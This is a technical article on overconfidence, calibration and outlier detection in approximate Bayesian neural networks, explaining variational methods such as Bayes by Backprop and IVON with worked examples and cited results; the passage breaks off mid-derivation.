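# Overconfidence and Outlier Detection in Approximate Bayesian Neural Networks

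## Bayesian neural networks and the measures of their confidence

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. Ordinary training finds one value for each weight, so the network gives one prediction per input. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions from many settings of the weights, and settings count for more if they fit the training data well and were plausible before training. The predictions agree where the data determine the answer, but can differ elsewhere, and their spread measures how much uncertainty remains given the data.

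Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, trace Bayesian neural networks to work by David MacKay in 1992 and Radford Neal in 1995. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Denmark, gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs, which returns some value even for a picture of a pizza. The appeal of the Bayesian approach is that such a value could come with a warning. Computing the exact distribution over the weights is infeasible for a network of practical size, so researchers fit a simpler one. According to the thesis, richer distributions take more computation to fit, while those that are too simple bring little or no advantage over an ordinary network.

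### From prior to prediction

Write $w$ for all the weights together and $D = \{(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)\}$ for the training data. The prior $p(w)$ is a distribution over the weights chosen before seeing the data, usually an independent normal distribution for each weight. The likelihood is the probability of the observed outputs under one particular setting of the weights:

$$p(D\mid w)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid x_i,w).$$

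In classification, $p(y\mid x,w)$ is the list of class probabilities that the network puts out. In regression it is usually a normal distribution centred on the network's output $f_w(x)$, with some noise variance $\sigma^2$. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)},\qquad p(D)=\int p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

The denominator $p(D)$ is the evidence. To predict the output $y$ at a new input $x$, one averages over the posterior, which yields the predictive distribution:

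$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw.$$

A prior over a network's weights is also a prior over functions, and a standard choice for the weights can imply implausible functions. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe a network with four hidden layers of 50 units and a standard normal prior on every weight. Under this prior, the network's output at the origin has a standard deviation of about 1,000, while the data normally have a scale of about 1. They therefore divide the prior variance of each weight by the number of inputs to its layer.

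Some models do have a posterior with an exact formula. In linear regression with normal noise and a normal prior, the logarithm of the likelihood is quadratic in the weights, and so is the logarithm of the prior. Their sum is quadratic too, so the posterior is again normal. Statisticians call such a pairing conjugate. A hidden layer breaks it. Take the smallest possible network, $f(x)=v\cdot\max(0,ux)$, with two weights $u$ and $v$. The squared error now contains the term $u^2v^2x^2$ wherever $ux$ is positive, the log-posterior is no longer quadratic, and the evidence integral has no general formula. For two weights a computer could still add up the integral on a grid. With 100 grid values per weight, ten weights already need $10^{20}$ evaluations, and Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that modern networks have millions or billions of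 weights. The shape of the posterior adds to the trouble. Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged, so under a prior that treats the units alike, every peak of the posterior has a copy for every ordering of the units. (An exact formula does return in the limit of infinitely wide layers with Gaussian noise, which makes that limit useful as a yardstick.)

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a distribution $q(w)$ from a manageable family, the variational posterior. It picks the member of the family with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to the posterior, where

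$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\int q(w)\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\,dw$$

measures how far $q$ departs from $p$ and equals zero only if the two coincide. At first sight this is no help, because the divergence contains the unknown posterior. Substituting Bayes' rule gives a way round:

$$\log p(D)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(D\mid w)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)}_{\text{ELBO}}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big).$$

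The left side does not depend on $q$. Raising the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, must therefore lower the divergence to the posterior by the same amount, and the ELBO contains only things one can calculate or estimate. The method called Bayes by Backprop maximises it for a mean-field Gaussian, a $q$ in which every weight has its own independent normal distribution. Prediction then uses $M$ draws $w_1,\dots,w_M$ from $q$:

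$$p(y\mid x,D)\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,w_m).$$

This approximation has two sources of error: the finite number of samples and any difference between $q$ and the posterior. Drawing more samples reduces the sampling error but does not bring $q$ closer to the posterior.

### Three meanings of overconfidence

A model is overconfident if its predictions are more certain than is warranted. Authors judge this by the model's accuracy, by the posterior, or by the model's behavior on inputs unlike its training data, and they often use "overconfident" for all three.

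The most familiar way to judge a classifier's confidence is to compare it with its accuracy. If a well-calibrated classifier assigns probability 0.8 to its chosen class on each of 100 test images, about 80 of the choices should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared a five-layer network of 1998 design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deeper network was right more often, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. In their experiments, greater depth, greater width and weaker regularisation were each associated with worse calibration, though they did not claim to have shown the cause. In regression, an overconfident model's 90% intervals contain fewer than 90% of the test values.

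Comparing an approximation $q$ with the exact posterior requires no test labels. Let $\mathbb{V}_q[f(x)]$ be the function variance, the variance of the network's output at input $x$ over weights drawn from $q$. The approximation is overconfident at $x$ if its function variance is lower than that under the exact posterior. Foong and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 50 units on two separate clusters of points. They used a long-running sampler and the infinite-width limit as stand-ins for the exact posterior. The two gave almost indistinguishable results, with markedly larger function variance between the clusters than at the data. The mean-field Gaussian was as confident between the clusters as at the data. It would be overconfident there by this definition even if its average prediction were perfectly accurate. Matching the exact posterior does not guarantee being right,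 because the posterior depends on the prior and likelihood, which may be poor choices.

Accuracy often loses its meaning for outliers, which are inputs from a distribution other than that of the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which on average assigned 91% probability to some digit. Noise has no correct digit, and there is no settled view of how confident the classifier should be. Under a strict standard, it should assign 10% to each of the ten digits. A looser standard is that it should reliably be less confident on noise than on real digits.

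These faults can occur separately, and simple models show it best.

A Bayesian linear regression with its noise variance set too low is overconfident only relative to its accuracy. On ordinary test data, its intervals are too narrow and miss too often. But its posterior is computed exactly, so its function variance cannot be smaller than the exact posterior's. That variance also grows with distance from the data, which gives remote outliers wide intervals.

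Suppose the noise variance is correctly set to 1, and an approximation has a quarter of the exact function variance everywhere, giving 0.01 instead of 0.04 at ordinary inputs and 25 instead of 100 at a distant outlier. The variance of a prediction is the noise variance plus the function variance. At ordinary inputs, the standard deviation of a prediction is therefore 1.005 instead of 1.020, a difference of 1.5% that no test set of normal size would reveal. The outlier still stands out, with a standard deviation of about 5, even though the approximation is missing three quarters of the posterior's function variance. Something like this happens in practice. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that mean-field variational inference fails to give calibrated uncertainty in the gaps between data, and that the standard test splits of the UCI datasets, the usual small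 regression benchmarks, do not adequately test for it.

A model can be confident on outliers even when its posterior is exact and it is well calibrated on ordinary data. For example, a model for medical scans could ignore the scan and estimate only the share of healthy patients, with a beta prior that gives an exact posterior. If 95% of patients are healthy, the model predicts "healthy" with a probability of about 0.95 every time and is right about 95% of the time. It also assigns that probability to random noise. Nobody would deploy this model, but large networks can fail in a similar way. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that calibration on data like the training set is a weak predictor of behaviour once the data shift.

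### Error rate, log-likelihood and calibration error

The error rate is the share of test inputs for which the class with the highest predicted probability is wrong. It takes no account of how high that probability was. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) does:

$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,D),$$

where the sum runs over $n$ test examples. A confident mistake costs a great deal, and in expectation only the true class probabilities achieve the minimum. The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Guo and colleagues followed the training of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, they found a stretch in which the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the NLL on the same test data got worse. The network was learning to choose better and to state its probabilities worse.

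Expected calibration error (ECE) isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy. Sort the test predictions into $B$ bins by the probability of the chosen class, and let bin $b$ hold the set $S_b$ of predictions. Then

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|S_b|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(S_b)-\mathrm{conf}(S_b)\big|,$$

with $\mathrm{acc}$ the share of correct predictions in the bin and $\mathrm{conf}$ their average confidence. Ten predictions at confidence 0.9, of which seven are correct, all fall into one bin. Accuracy is 0.7, the gap is 0.2, and since there is no other bin the ECE is 0.2 as well. If the task has two classes, the NLL is

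$$-\tfrac{1}{10}(7\ln 0.9+3\ln 0.1)\approx 0.76.$$

If the model had made the same ten choices at confidence 0.7, the ECE would drop to zero and the NLL to 0.61. The error rate would still be 30%.

ECE has weaknesses that matter when comparing methods. Because it uses absolute errors, it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Within a bin, overconfidence on hard inputs cancels underconfidence on easy ones. The result also depends on the number of bins chosen. Arbel and colleagues note that a classifier that ignores its input and always predicts the overall class frequencies has a perfect ECE of 0. A low ECE therefore means little without the error rate or the NLL.

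Temperature scaling, a simple repair for poor calibration, further complicates comparisons. It divides the network's raw class scores by one constant, chosen on held-out data, before turning them into probabilities. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this doesn't change accuracy, because the highest score stays the highest. Arbel and colleagues say that Bayesian networks beat ordinary ones most consistently on calibration, but that for at least one Bayesian method the advantage becomes marginal if every competitor is rescaled first. A reported gain in ECE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the ordinary network's temperature was tuned.

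### Ranking outliers above ordinary inputs

An outlier detector needs an uncertainty score $s(x)$ for each input, such as one minus the confidence, and a threshold above which it raises an alarm. The outlier AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, judges the score without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random ordinary input:

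$$\mathrm{AUC}=P\big(s(x_{\text{out}})>s(x_{\text{in}})\big)+\tfrac12 P\big(s(x_{\text{out}})=s(x_{\text{in}})\big).$$

Suppose three ordinary inputs have scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two outliers have scores of 0.5 and 0.9. Pairing each outlier with each ordinary input gives six pairs. The outlier at 0.9 scores higher than all three ordinary inputs, and the one at 0.5 scores higher than two of them. The outlier has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

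Halve every score and the same five pairs are won, so the AUC is still 0.83. Calibration does change. If the scores are one minus the confidence of a ten-class classifier, halving them lifts the average confidence on the ordinary inputs from 0.67 to 0.83, while the number of correct answers stays where it was. AUC measures ranking and is blind to calibration. (Temperature scaling is not quite such a harmless operation: with more than two classes it can reorder inputs and so alter the AUC.)

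This explains how the digit classifier of Hendrycks and Gimpel could average 91% confidence on noise and still separate noise from digits with an AUC of 0.90. It assigned even higher confidence to most digits. Their classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both averaged 77% confidence on noise, but the AUC was 0.97 for one and 0.88 for the other. Average confidence on outliers therefore does not determine how well a detector will work, and a good AUC is not evidence that the probabilities can be trusted.

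A working detector needs a threshold, and the usual summary of its performance is the false-positive rate at 95% detection. This rate depends on which group counts as positive. If outliers are the positives, the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of them, and the rate is the share of ordinary inputs wrongly flagged. Many papers on outlier detection instead treat ordinary inputs as the positives. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary inputs and report the share of outliers that are also accepted, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the same definition. The two definitions give different rates for the five scores above. Catching both outliers requires a threshold just below 0.5, which also flags one of the three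 ordinary inputs. Accepting all three ordinary inputs requires a threshold just above 0.6, which misses one of the two outliers. The AUC is the same whichever group is called positive.

A detector can have an excellent AUC but a poor false-positive rate. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on crops from another image collection, Liang and colleagues found that plain softmax confidence reached an AUC of 0.953. At the threshold that accepted 95% of the ordinary images, it also accepted 34.7% of the outliers. Detection is also harder when outliers are rare, which neither number reflects. If 10 inputs in 10,000 are outliers, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary inputs raises about 500 false alarms to find those 10.

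### Average entropy and disagreement

One minus the confidence looks only at the top class. Predictive entropy uses the whole averaged distribution $\bar p(y\mid x)=\frac1M\sum_m p(y\mid x,w_m)$:

$$H[\bar p]=-\sum_{c}\bar p(y=c\mid x)\log\bar p(y=c\mid x).$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Because a Bayesian network supplies $M$ separate predictions, one can split it in two:

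$$H[\bar p]=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H\big[p(y\mid x,w_m)\big]}_{\text{average entropy}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x,w_m)\,\|\,\bar p\big)}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

Disagreement estimates the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much one expects to learn about the weights from seeing the label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) uses predictive entropy and this mutual information as baseline scores for detecting outliers.

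An example with two sampled networks and two classes shows the difference. If both networks predict 50–50, the predictive entropy is 1 bit, all of it average entropy. This is the desired result for a blurred digit that could be a 1 or a 7, where more training data would not help. If one network gives the first class a probability of 1 and the other gives the second class a probability of 1, the averaged prediction is again 50–50 and the predictive entropy is again 1 bit, but now all of it is disagreement. The average entropy is usually called aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, and the disagreement is called epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance about the weights. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that this division is a modelling convention, since the same variation may count as either kind depending on the model. They also cite a criticism by Wimmer and colleagues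 that the disagreement can be too small when the sampled networks give diffuse predictions. For example, if one network predicts 60–40 and the other 40–60, they favour opposite classes, yet the disagreement is only 0.03 bits.

An ordinary network has $M = 1$, so its disagreement is always zero. A Bayesian network's disagreement depends on how widely $q$ spreads the functions, so a variational posterior with too little function variance tends to produce too little disagreement. This harms outlier detection when $q$ removes a larger share of the disagreement from outliers than from ordinary inputs. If $q$ cut disagreement by the same factor at every input, the AUC of the disagreement score would not change.

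## Bayes by Backprop: fitting an independent Gaussian to every weight

Bayes by Backprop fits a mean-field Gaussian with the same tools that train an ordinary network. Hinton and van Camp proposed a variational approximation for network weights in 1993, and Graves returned to the idea in 2011, but his gradient estimates were biased. In *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) removed the bias and extended the method to non-Gaussian priors. Each weight has two trainable parameters instead of one.

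### One training step

The two numbers for weight $i$ are its mean $\mu_i$ and a scale parameter $\rho_i$. The softplus function turns $\rho_i$ into a standard deviation:

$$\sigma_i=\log(1+e^{\rho_i}).$$

This keeps $\sigma_i$ positive whatever value $\rho_i$ takes. For example, $\rho_i=0$ gives a standard deviation of about 0.69, and $\rho_i=-5$ gives about 0.0067. Training repeats four steps:

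1. Draw a number $\varepsilon_i$ from a standard normal distribution for every weight.
2. Set $w_i=\mu_i+\sigma_i\varepsilon_i$.
3. Run the network with these weights and compute the loss $f=\log q(w)-\log p(w)-\log p(D\mid w)$.
4. Compute the gradients of $f$ with respect to every $\mu_i$ and $\rho_i$, and move both a small step downhill.

The average of $f$ over the noise is the negative ELBO, so lowering that average fits $q$. The second step makes this possible by writing $w_i$ as an ordinary function of $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$, with all the randomness in $\varepsilon_i$. We can then differentiate $w_i$ with respect to $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$, which we couldn't do if we drew it directly from $q$.

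Let $g_i$ be the derivative of $-\log p(w)-\log p(D\mid w)$ with respect to $w_i$. This is the gradient that backpropagation computes in ordinary regularised training, except that it is taken at the sampled weights. For a Gaussian $q$ the gradients of the loss simplify to

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial\mu_i}=g_i,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial\sigma_i}=g_i\varepsilon_i-\frac{1}{\sigma_i}.$$

The gradient for $\rho_i$ is the second expression times the slope of the softplus, $1/(1+e^{-\rho_i})$.

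The term $-1/\sigma_i$ always pushes the standard deviation up. The term $g_i\varepsilon_i$ pushes it down if the loss curves upwards in that weight, and its average is $\sigma_i$ times the average curvature. The two balance at

$$\sigma_i^2=\frac{1}{\text{average curvature of }-\log p(w)-\log p(D\mid w)\text{ in }w_i}.$$

A weight that strongly affects the fit therefore gets a small variance. If a weight has no effect on the fit, only the prior contributes curvature, so with a normal prior the weight's variance equals the prior's.

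### Minibatches, the prior and the MNIST results

Training uses minibatches, small random subsets of the data, but the KL term belongs to the whole dataset. With $M$ minibatches, the obvious choice is to add $1/M$ of the KL term to each. Blundell and colleagues instead gave minibatch $i$ the share

$$\pi_i=\frac{2^{M-i}}{2^M-1}.$$

The first minibatch then takes about half of the KL term, the next a quarter, and so on, so the shares still add up to one. Training used 50,000 handwritten digits in minibatches of 128, or 391 minibatches per pass. From the tenth minibatch onwards, the share is below a thousandth, so for nearly all of each pass, training fits the data alone.

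The loss needs only the value of $\log p(w)$ at the sampled weights, so any prior with a computable density will do. Blundell and colleagues proposed a scale mixture of two normal distributions for every weight:

$$p(w_i)=\pi\,\mathcal N(w_i\mid 0,\sigma_1^2)+(1-\pi)\,\mathcal N(w_i\mid 0,\sigma_2^2).$$

They tried values of $\sigma_1$ between about 0.14 and 1, and values of $\sigma_2$ below 0.003. The narrow component keeps many weights close to zero, while the wide component lets others grow with little penalty. They chose the settings using validation images. Learning the settings along with $q$ gave worse results, because a prior with few parameters quickly adapts to the poor initial weights.

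After training, each prediction is an average over weights drawn from $q$. The table gives the test error on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, for networks with two hidden layers. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary training method, and dropout switches off random hidden units during training.

| Units per layer | SGD | SGD with dropout | Bayes by Backprop, Gaussian prior | Bayes by Backprop, scale mixture |
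|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.83% | 1.51% | 1.82% | 1.36% |
| 800 | 1.84% | 1.33% | 1.99% | 1.34% |
| 1,200 | 1.88% | 1.36% | 2.04% | 1.32% |

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The test set has 10,000 images, so the gap between 1.32% and 1.36% error is four images. The prior mattered much more. With a Gaussian prior, the two larger Bayesian networks did worse than plain SGD, and switching to the scale mixture cut the largest network's error by 0.72 percentage points.

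The evidence on uncertainty was more limited. Blundell and colleagues plotted a regression in which the intervals widened away from the data. They also tested the network on a game of choosing which mushrooms to eat, in which eating a poisonous one lost the player 35 points half of the time. Their network explored from the start, while one that always took the apparently best action ate nothing for about 1,000 steps. They reported neither calibration error nor outlier AUC. They acknowledged that variational methods tend to underestimate uncertainty, but saw no harm from this in the game.

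### Two correlated weights

Bayesian linear regression with two weights shows exactly where the uncertainty goes. Let the output be $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, with noise variance 1.9 and independent normal priors of mean 0 and variance 1.9 on the weights. Suppose there are nine training examples, all at the input $(1,1)$. They determine the sum $w_1+w_2$ fairly well but contain no information about the difference, since raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount changes no prediction at $(1,1)$. The posterior is normal, and each weight has variance 1 and correlation $-0.9$ with the other:

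$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.9\\-0.9&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The best mean-field Gaussian has the same means. If its variances are $s_1$ and $s_2$, its divergence from the posterior is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\tfrac12\left[\frac{s_1+s_2}{0.19}-\ln s_1-\ln s_2+\ln 0.19-2\right].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $s_1$ to zero gives $s_1 = 1 - 0.81 = 0.19$, and $s_2$ has the same value. This is the variance one weight would have if the other were fixed. It also follows from the balance described above, because the curvature of the loss in each weight is $1/0.19$.

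The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, averages over draws from $q$, so it heavily penalises draws where the posterior has almost no probability. Here the posterior is a narrow ridge, with variance 1.9 along its length and only 0.1 across it. A Gaussian with independent weights of equal variance is round, so if it were as long as the ridge, it would also extend well beyond the ridge's sides. Reducing the variances from 1 to 0.19 lowers the divergence from 3.43 to 0.83.

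The forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, averages over draws from the posterior and penalises $q$ for giving any of them low density. The mean-field Gaussian that minimises it keeps each weight's variance of 1. The table compares the function variance $\Sigma_{11}x_1^2+\Sigma_{22}x_2^2+2\Sigma_{12}x_1x_2$ for all three distributions. The last row uses function variance as the outlier score, with ordinary inputs at $(1,1)$ and outliers at $(1,-1)$.

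| | Exact posterior | Mean-field, reverse KL | Mean-field, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function variance at $(1,1)$ | 0.2 | 0.38 | 2 |
| Function variance at $(1,-1)$ | 3.8 | 0.38 | 2 |
| Outlier AUC | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three distributions have the same means, so they make the same predictions and errors. The exact posterior separates the inputs because its covariance term is negative at $(1,1)$ and positive at $(1,-1)$. The mean-field Gaussians lack this term, so they give both inputs the same score. Forward KL avoids the shrinkage but still has an AUC of 0.5, so the poor ranking comes from the lost correlation.

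The function variance at $(1,-1)$ is also 3.8 under the prior. The nine examples contain no information about this input, so the exact posterior is as uncertain there as the prior, but the reverse-KL approximation has removed nine tenths of the uncertainty. At $(1,1)$, the approximation has almost twice the exact function variance. This excess is small relative to the noise, so a calibration test on ordinary inputs would find slight underconfidence at most.

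Minimising the forward divergence is impractical for a network because it needs averages over the unknown posterior. Heek (2018), in *Well-Calibrated Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested approximate divergences between reverse and forward KL, though for dropout instead of a mean-field Gaussian. He compared the observed error on MNIST with the expected error, which is the average of one minus the confidence. Under reverse KL the observed error was 0.46% and the expected error 0.50%, so the network was slightly underconfident. Halfway towards forward KL the figures were 0.50% and 0.40%, a move towards overconfidence and the opposite of what he had expected. These gaps are at most ten digits, but they suggest that the direction of the divergence alone is not a safe guide to a network's confidence. Theorems on networks with independent weights and hidden layers also give a more complicated picture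 than this regression.

### Noisy gradients

In the simplest implementation, each training step draws all the weights once at random and uses them for every example in the minibatch, so averaging over the minibatch cancels little of the noise. If sharing weights gives the gradients of different examples a correlation of 0.5, averaging 128 of them reduces the variance only to about half that of a single gradient. With no correlation, it would fall to 1/128.

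Kingma, Salimans and Welling proposed local reparameterisation in 2015. The input to a hidden unit is a sum of weights multiplied by the activations $z_i$ of the previous layer. A sum of independent normal variables is itself normal, so one can draw the sum directly:

$$a_j=\sum_i\mu_{ij}z_i+\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_{ij}^2z_i^2}\;\varepsilon_j.$$

Each example gets its own noise, drawn once per unit instead of once per weight. A convolutional layer complicates this because it applies the same weights at many positions in an image, and separate draws at each position no longer correspond to a single set of weights.

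Flipout (Wen et al., 2018) avoids this problem. It draws one random perturbation of the weights for the whole minibatch, then flips the signs of its entries in a different random pattern for each example. Normal noise is symmetric around zero, so the flips don't change the distribution of the perturbation. Because the patterns differ, the noise of different examples largely cancels out.

Deterministic variational inference, proposed by Wu and colleagues in 2019, calculates the means and covariances of each layer's activations and passes them to the next layer, without sampling any weights. This eliminates sampling noise but introduces an approximation, since the method treats the inputs of every layer as normally distributed.

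None of these remedies changes the family of $q$, so none could recover the missing correlation in the two-weight example. They can only help a network get closer to the best mean-field Gaussian, which may not improve its predictions. In the undated poster *Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Antorán, Liu and colleagues reran Bayes by Backprop on MNIST with two layers of 1,200 units. The error was 2.60% with a Gaussian prior and 2.61% with local reparameterisation, compared with 1.58% for an ordinary network with a single best setting of the weights. The Bayesian network was underconfident at high probabilities, while the ordinary one was overconfident.

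Heek also found no significant difference between the two ways of sampling. His weight variances kept growing during training, which made the network underconfident and less accurate. He got good calibration by starting with small variances and stopping training before they settled, which gave an observed error of 0.67% and an expected error of 0.68%. A faster optimiser, or larger steps for the variances, gave a much higher ELBO but a very poor fit to the data, so the problem was the objective rather than the optimiser. The KL term adds a penalty for every weight, and Heek notes that it is typically at least ten times as large as the likelihood term.

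### Hidden units that switch off

One way to lower the KL term is to stop using parts of the network. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, used a mean-field Gaussian to fit a network with one hidden layer of 50 units to data on Boston house prices. For 39 units, the distribution over the outgoing weight was concentrated near zero and the distributions over all the incoming weights had reverted to the prior, so only 11 units still contributed to the prediction.

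The reason is that a unit's incoming weights have no effect once its output weight is zero. They can return to the prior, where their KL cost is zero. Suppose the prior is a standard normal distribution and a useful incoming weight has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. Its KL cost is then

$$\tfrac12\left(0.1^2+1^2-1-\ln 0.1^2\right)\approx 2.3.$$

The house-price data have 13 inputs, so each hidden unit has 13 such weights, which together add about 30 nats to the KL term. Giving the unit's one output weight a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01 adds about 4.1 nats. Switching the unit off therefore raises the ELBO unless the unit improves the expected log-likelihood by enough to make up the difference.

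The optimiser might still have caused units to switch off, so Trippe and Turner tested this with artificial data. They drew a 50-unit network from the prior, used it to generate 5, 25 or 100 data points, and started the fit at the true weights with small variances, so the model was correct and the starting point was as good as it could be. Units still switched off, though fewer did with more data. The fitted functions became a small number of steps, one for each unit that stayed active. With so little data, the exact posterior should be unsure about most output weights, not confident that they are zero.

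On the house-price data, the log-likelihood of the averaged predictions improved and then got worse during training, on both the training and test sets. Overfitting does not explain the decline, because it would have hurt only the test set.

Trippe and Turner also compared three nested families of $q$ on six small regression datasets. The smallest had one fixed variance for the weights, the mean-field Gaussian learned a variance for each weight, and the largest also learned correlations within each layer. The largest family gave the worst predictions on five datasets and did about as well as the others on the sixth. On the yacht data, the average test log-likelihood was $-2.26$ for the largest family, $-1.00$ for the mean-field Gaussian and $-0.70$ for the fixed variance. The comparisons are not entirely fair, because Trippe and Turner could not use local reparameterisation for the largest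 family and tuned the fixed variance on held-out data, which directly favours good prediction. The two smaller families also differed only slightly on most datasets.

Blundell and colleagues had seen the same behaviour as an advantage. When they removed the 95% of weights with the smallest ratio of mean to standard deviation, the MNIST error rose only from 1.24% to 1.29%. Trippe and Turner regard this compressibility as a symptom of the fault. The results are consistent with both views, because a network can classify digits well with 5% of its weights even if the missing units can no longer contribute to the disagreement that should identify unfamiliar inputs.

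### Natural gradients and IVON

Ordinary gradient descent doesn't account for how much a step changes the distribution. Moving a mean by 0.1 barely changes the distribution if the standard deviation is 10, but changes it almost completely if the standard deviation is 0.01. Natural-gradient methods measure the step by the change in $q$. For a mean-field Gaussian, they divide the step in each mean by an estimate of the curvature, and the same estimate gives the variance. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) notes that this update closely resembles Adam, the standard optimiser that scales each step using a running average of squared gradients.

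Khan and colleagues introduced a method of this type, Variational Online Newton, in 2018. Osawa and colleagues scaled up a variant, VOGN, to the ImageNet photographs in 2019, but it had to square the gradient of every example separately, which about doubled the cost. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, removed this step in their Improved Variational Online Newton, or IVON. At sampled weights $w$, let $\hat g_i$ be the gradient of the average loss on a minibatch. IVON estimates the curvature as

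$$\hat h_i=\hat g_i\,\frac{w_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}$$

and keeps a running average $h_i$. The variance is then

$$\sigma_i^2=\frac{1}{\lambda(h_i+\delta)},$$

where $\lambda$ is normally the number of training examples and $\delta$ comes from the prior. This is the same balance of variance and curvature as in Bayes by Backprop. Single estimates $\hat h_i$ can be negative, so IVON adds a correction that keeps the running average positive.

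Shen and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer network. They used house numbers from SVHN and photographs of flowers from Flowers102 as outliers.

| Method | Error | NLL | ECE | AUC, house numbers | AUC, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 8.14% | 0.288 | 0.040 | 0.867 | 0.863 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 8.91% | 0.289 | 0.053 | 0.870 | 0.882 |
| VOGN | 7.63% | 0.226 | 0.008 | 0.893 | 0.890 |
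| IVON | 7.29% | 0.219 | 0.008 | 0.892 | 0.890 |

Bayes by Backprop and IVON both fit a mean-field Gaussian, but IVON's calibration error is less than a sixth of Bayes by Backprop's. Much of Bayes by Backprop's poor calibration on this task must therefore come from how it is trained, not from assuming the weights are independent. IVON improves outlier detection much less, by about two points of AUC on house numbers and one on flowers.

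IVON also works at a larger scale. A 50-layer network trained on ImageNet had an ECE of 0.022 with IVON, 0.038 with SGD and 0.066 with AdamW, a common version of Adam. A language model with 773 million weights, trained from scratch, made slightly better predictions with IVON than with AdamW, and training took nearly the same amount of computation.

Averaging over $q$ accounts for much of the gain in calibration. With an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, the mean weights of IVON alone had an ECE of 0.152, which was worse than the 0.113 of SGD. Averaging 64 networks drawn from $q$ brought it down to 0.021. (Rescaling the SGD network with a tuned temperature might have closed part of that gap.)

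Most of the later work uses IVON to adapt language models. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) applies it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a language model's weights and trains small added matrices. With Llama-3.2-3B on commonsense questions, accuracy was 1.3% higher than with AdamW and calibration error was 5.4% lower. Other Bayesian versions of LoRA had comparable calibration but lower accuracy. The distribution covers only the added matrices, so these figures don't measure uncertainty in the rest of the model. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) also uses IVON, varying the spread of $q$ to control exploration in reinforcement learning, and *DP-IVON-Gradsq* (2026) adapts the optimiser to training with privacy guarantees.

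IVON's reliability is less certain. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that IVON diverged in 14 of 20 runs on a network with 83 weights, even after an exhaustive search for good settings, while DMA converged every time. In the one IVON run that the paper plots, however, the NLL away from the training data was $-0.40$, better than DMA's 0.54. A tiny network with 200 training points is far from what IVON was designed for, so the result may not carry over to large models.

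### Down-weighting the KL term

Another common remedy for underfitting is to multiply the KL term by a factor $\tau$ below one:

$$\mathbb E_q[\log p(D\mid w)]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

Heek used $\tau=1/4$ for one version of Bayes by Backprop on MNIST and $\tau=1/2$ on pictures of clothing. Both networks were still underconfident. On MNIST, the expected error was 1.4% and the observed error was 0.79%.

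Dividing the expression by $\tau$ gives an ordinary ELBO in which the likelihood has the power $1/\tau$. The best $q$ therefore approximates

$$p_\tau(w\mid D)\propto p(D\mid w)^{1/\tau}\,p(w)$$

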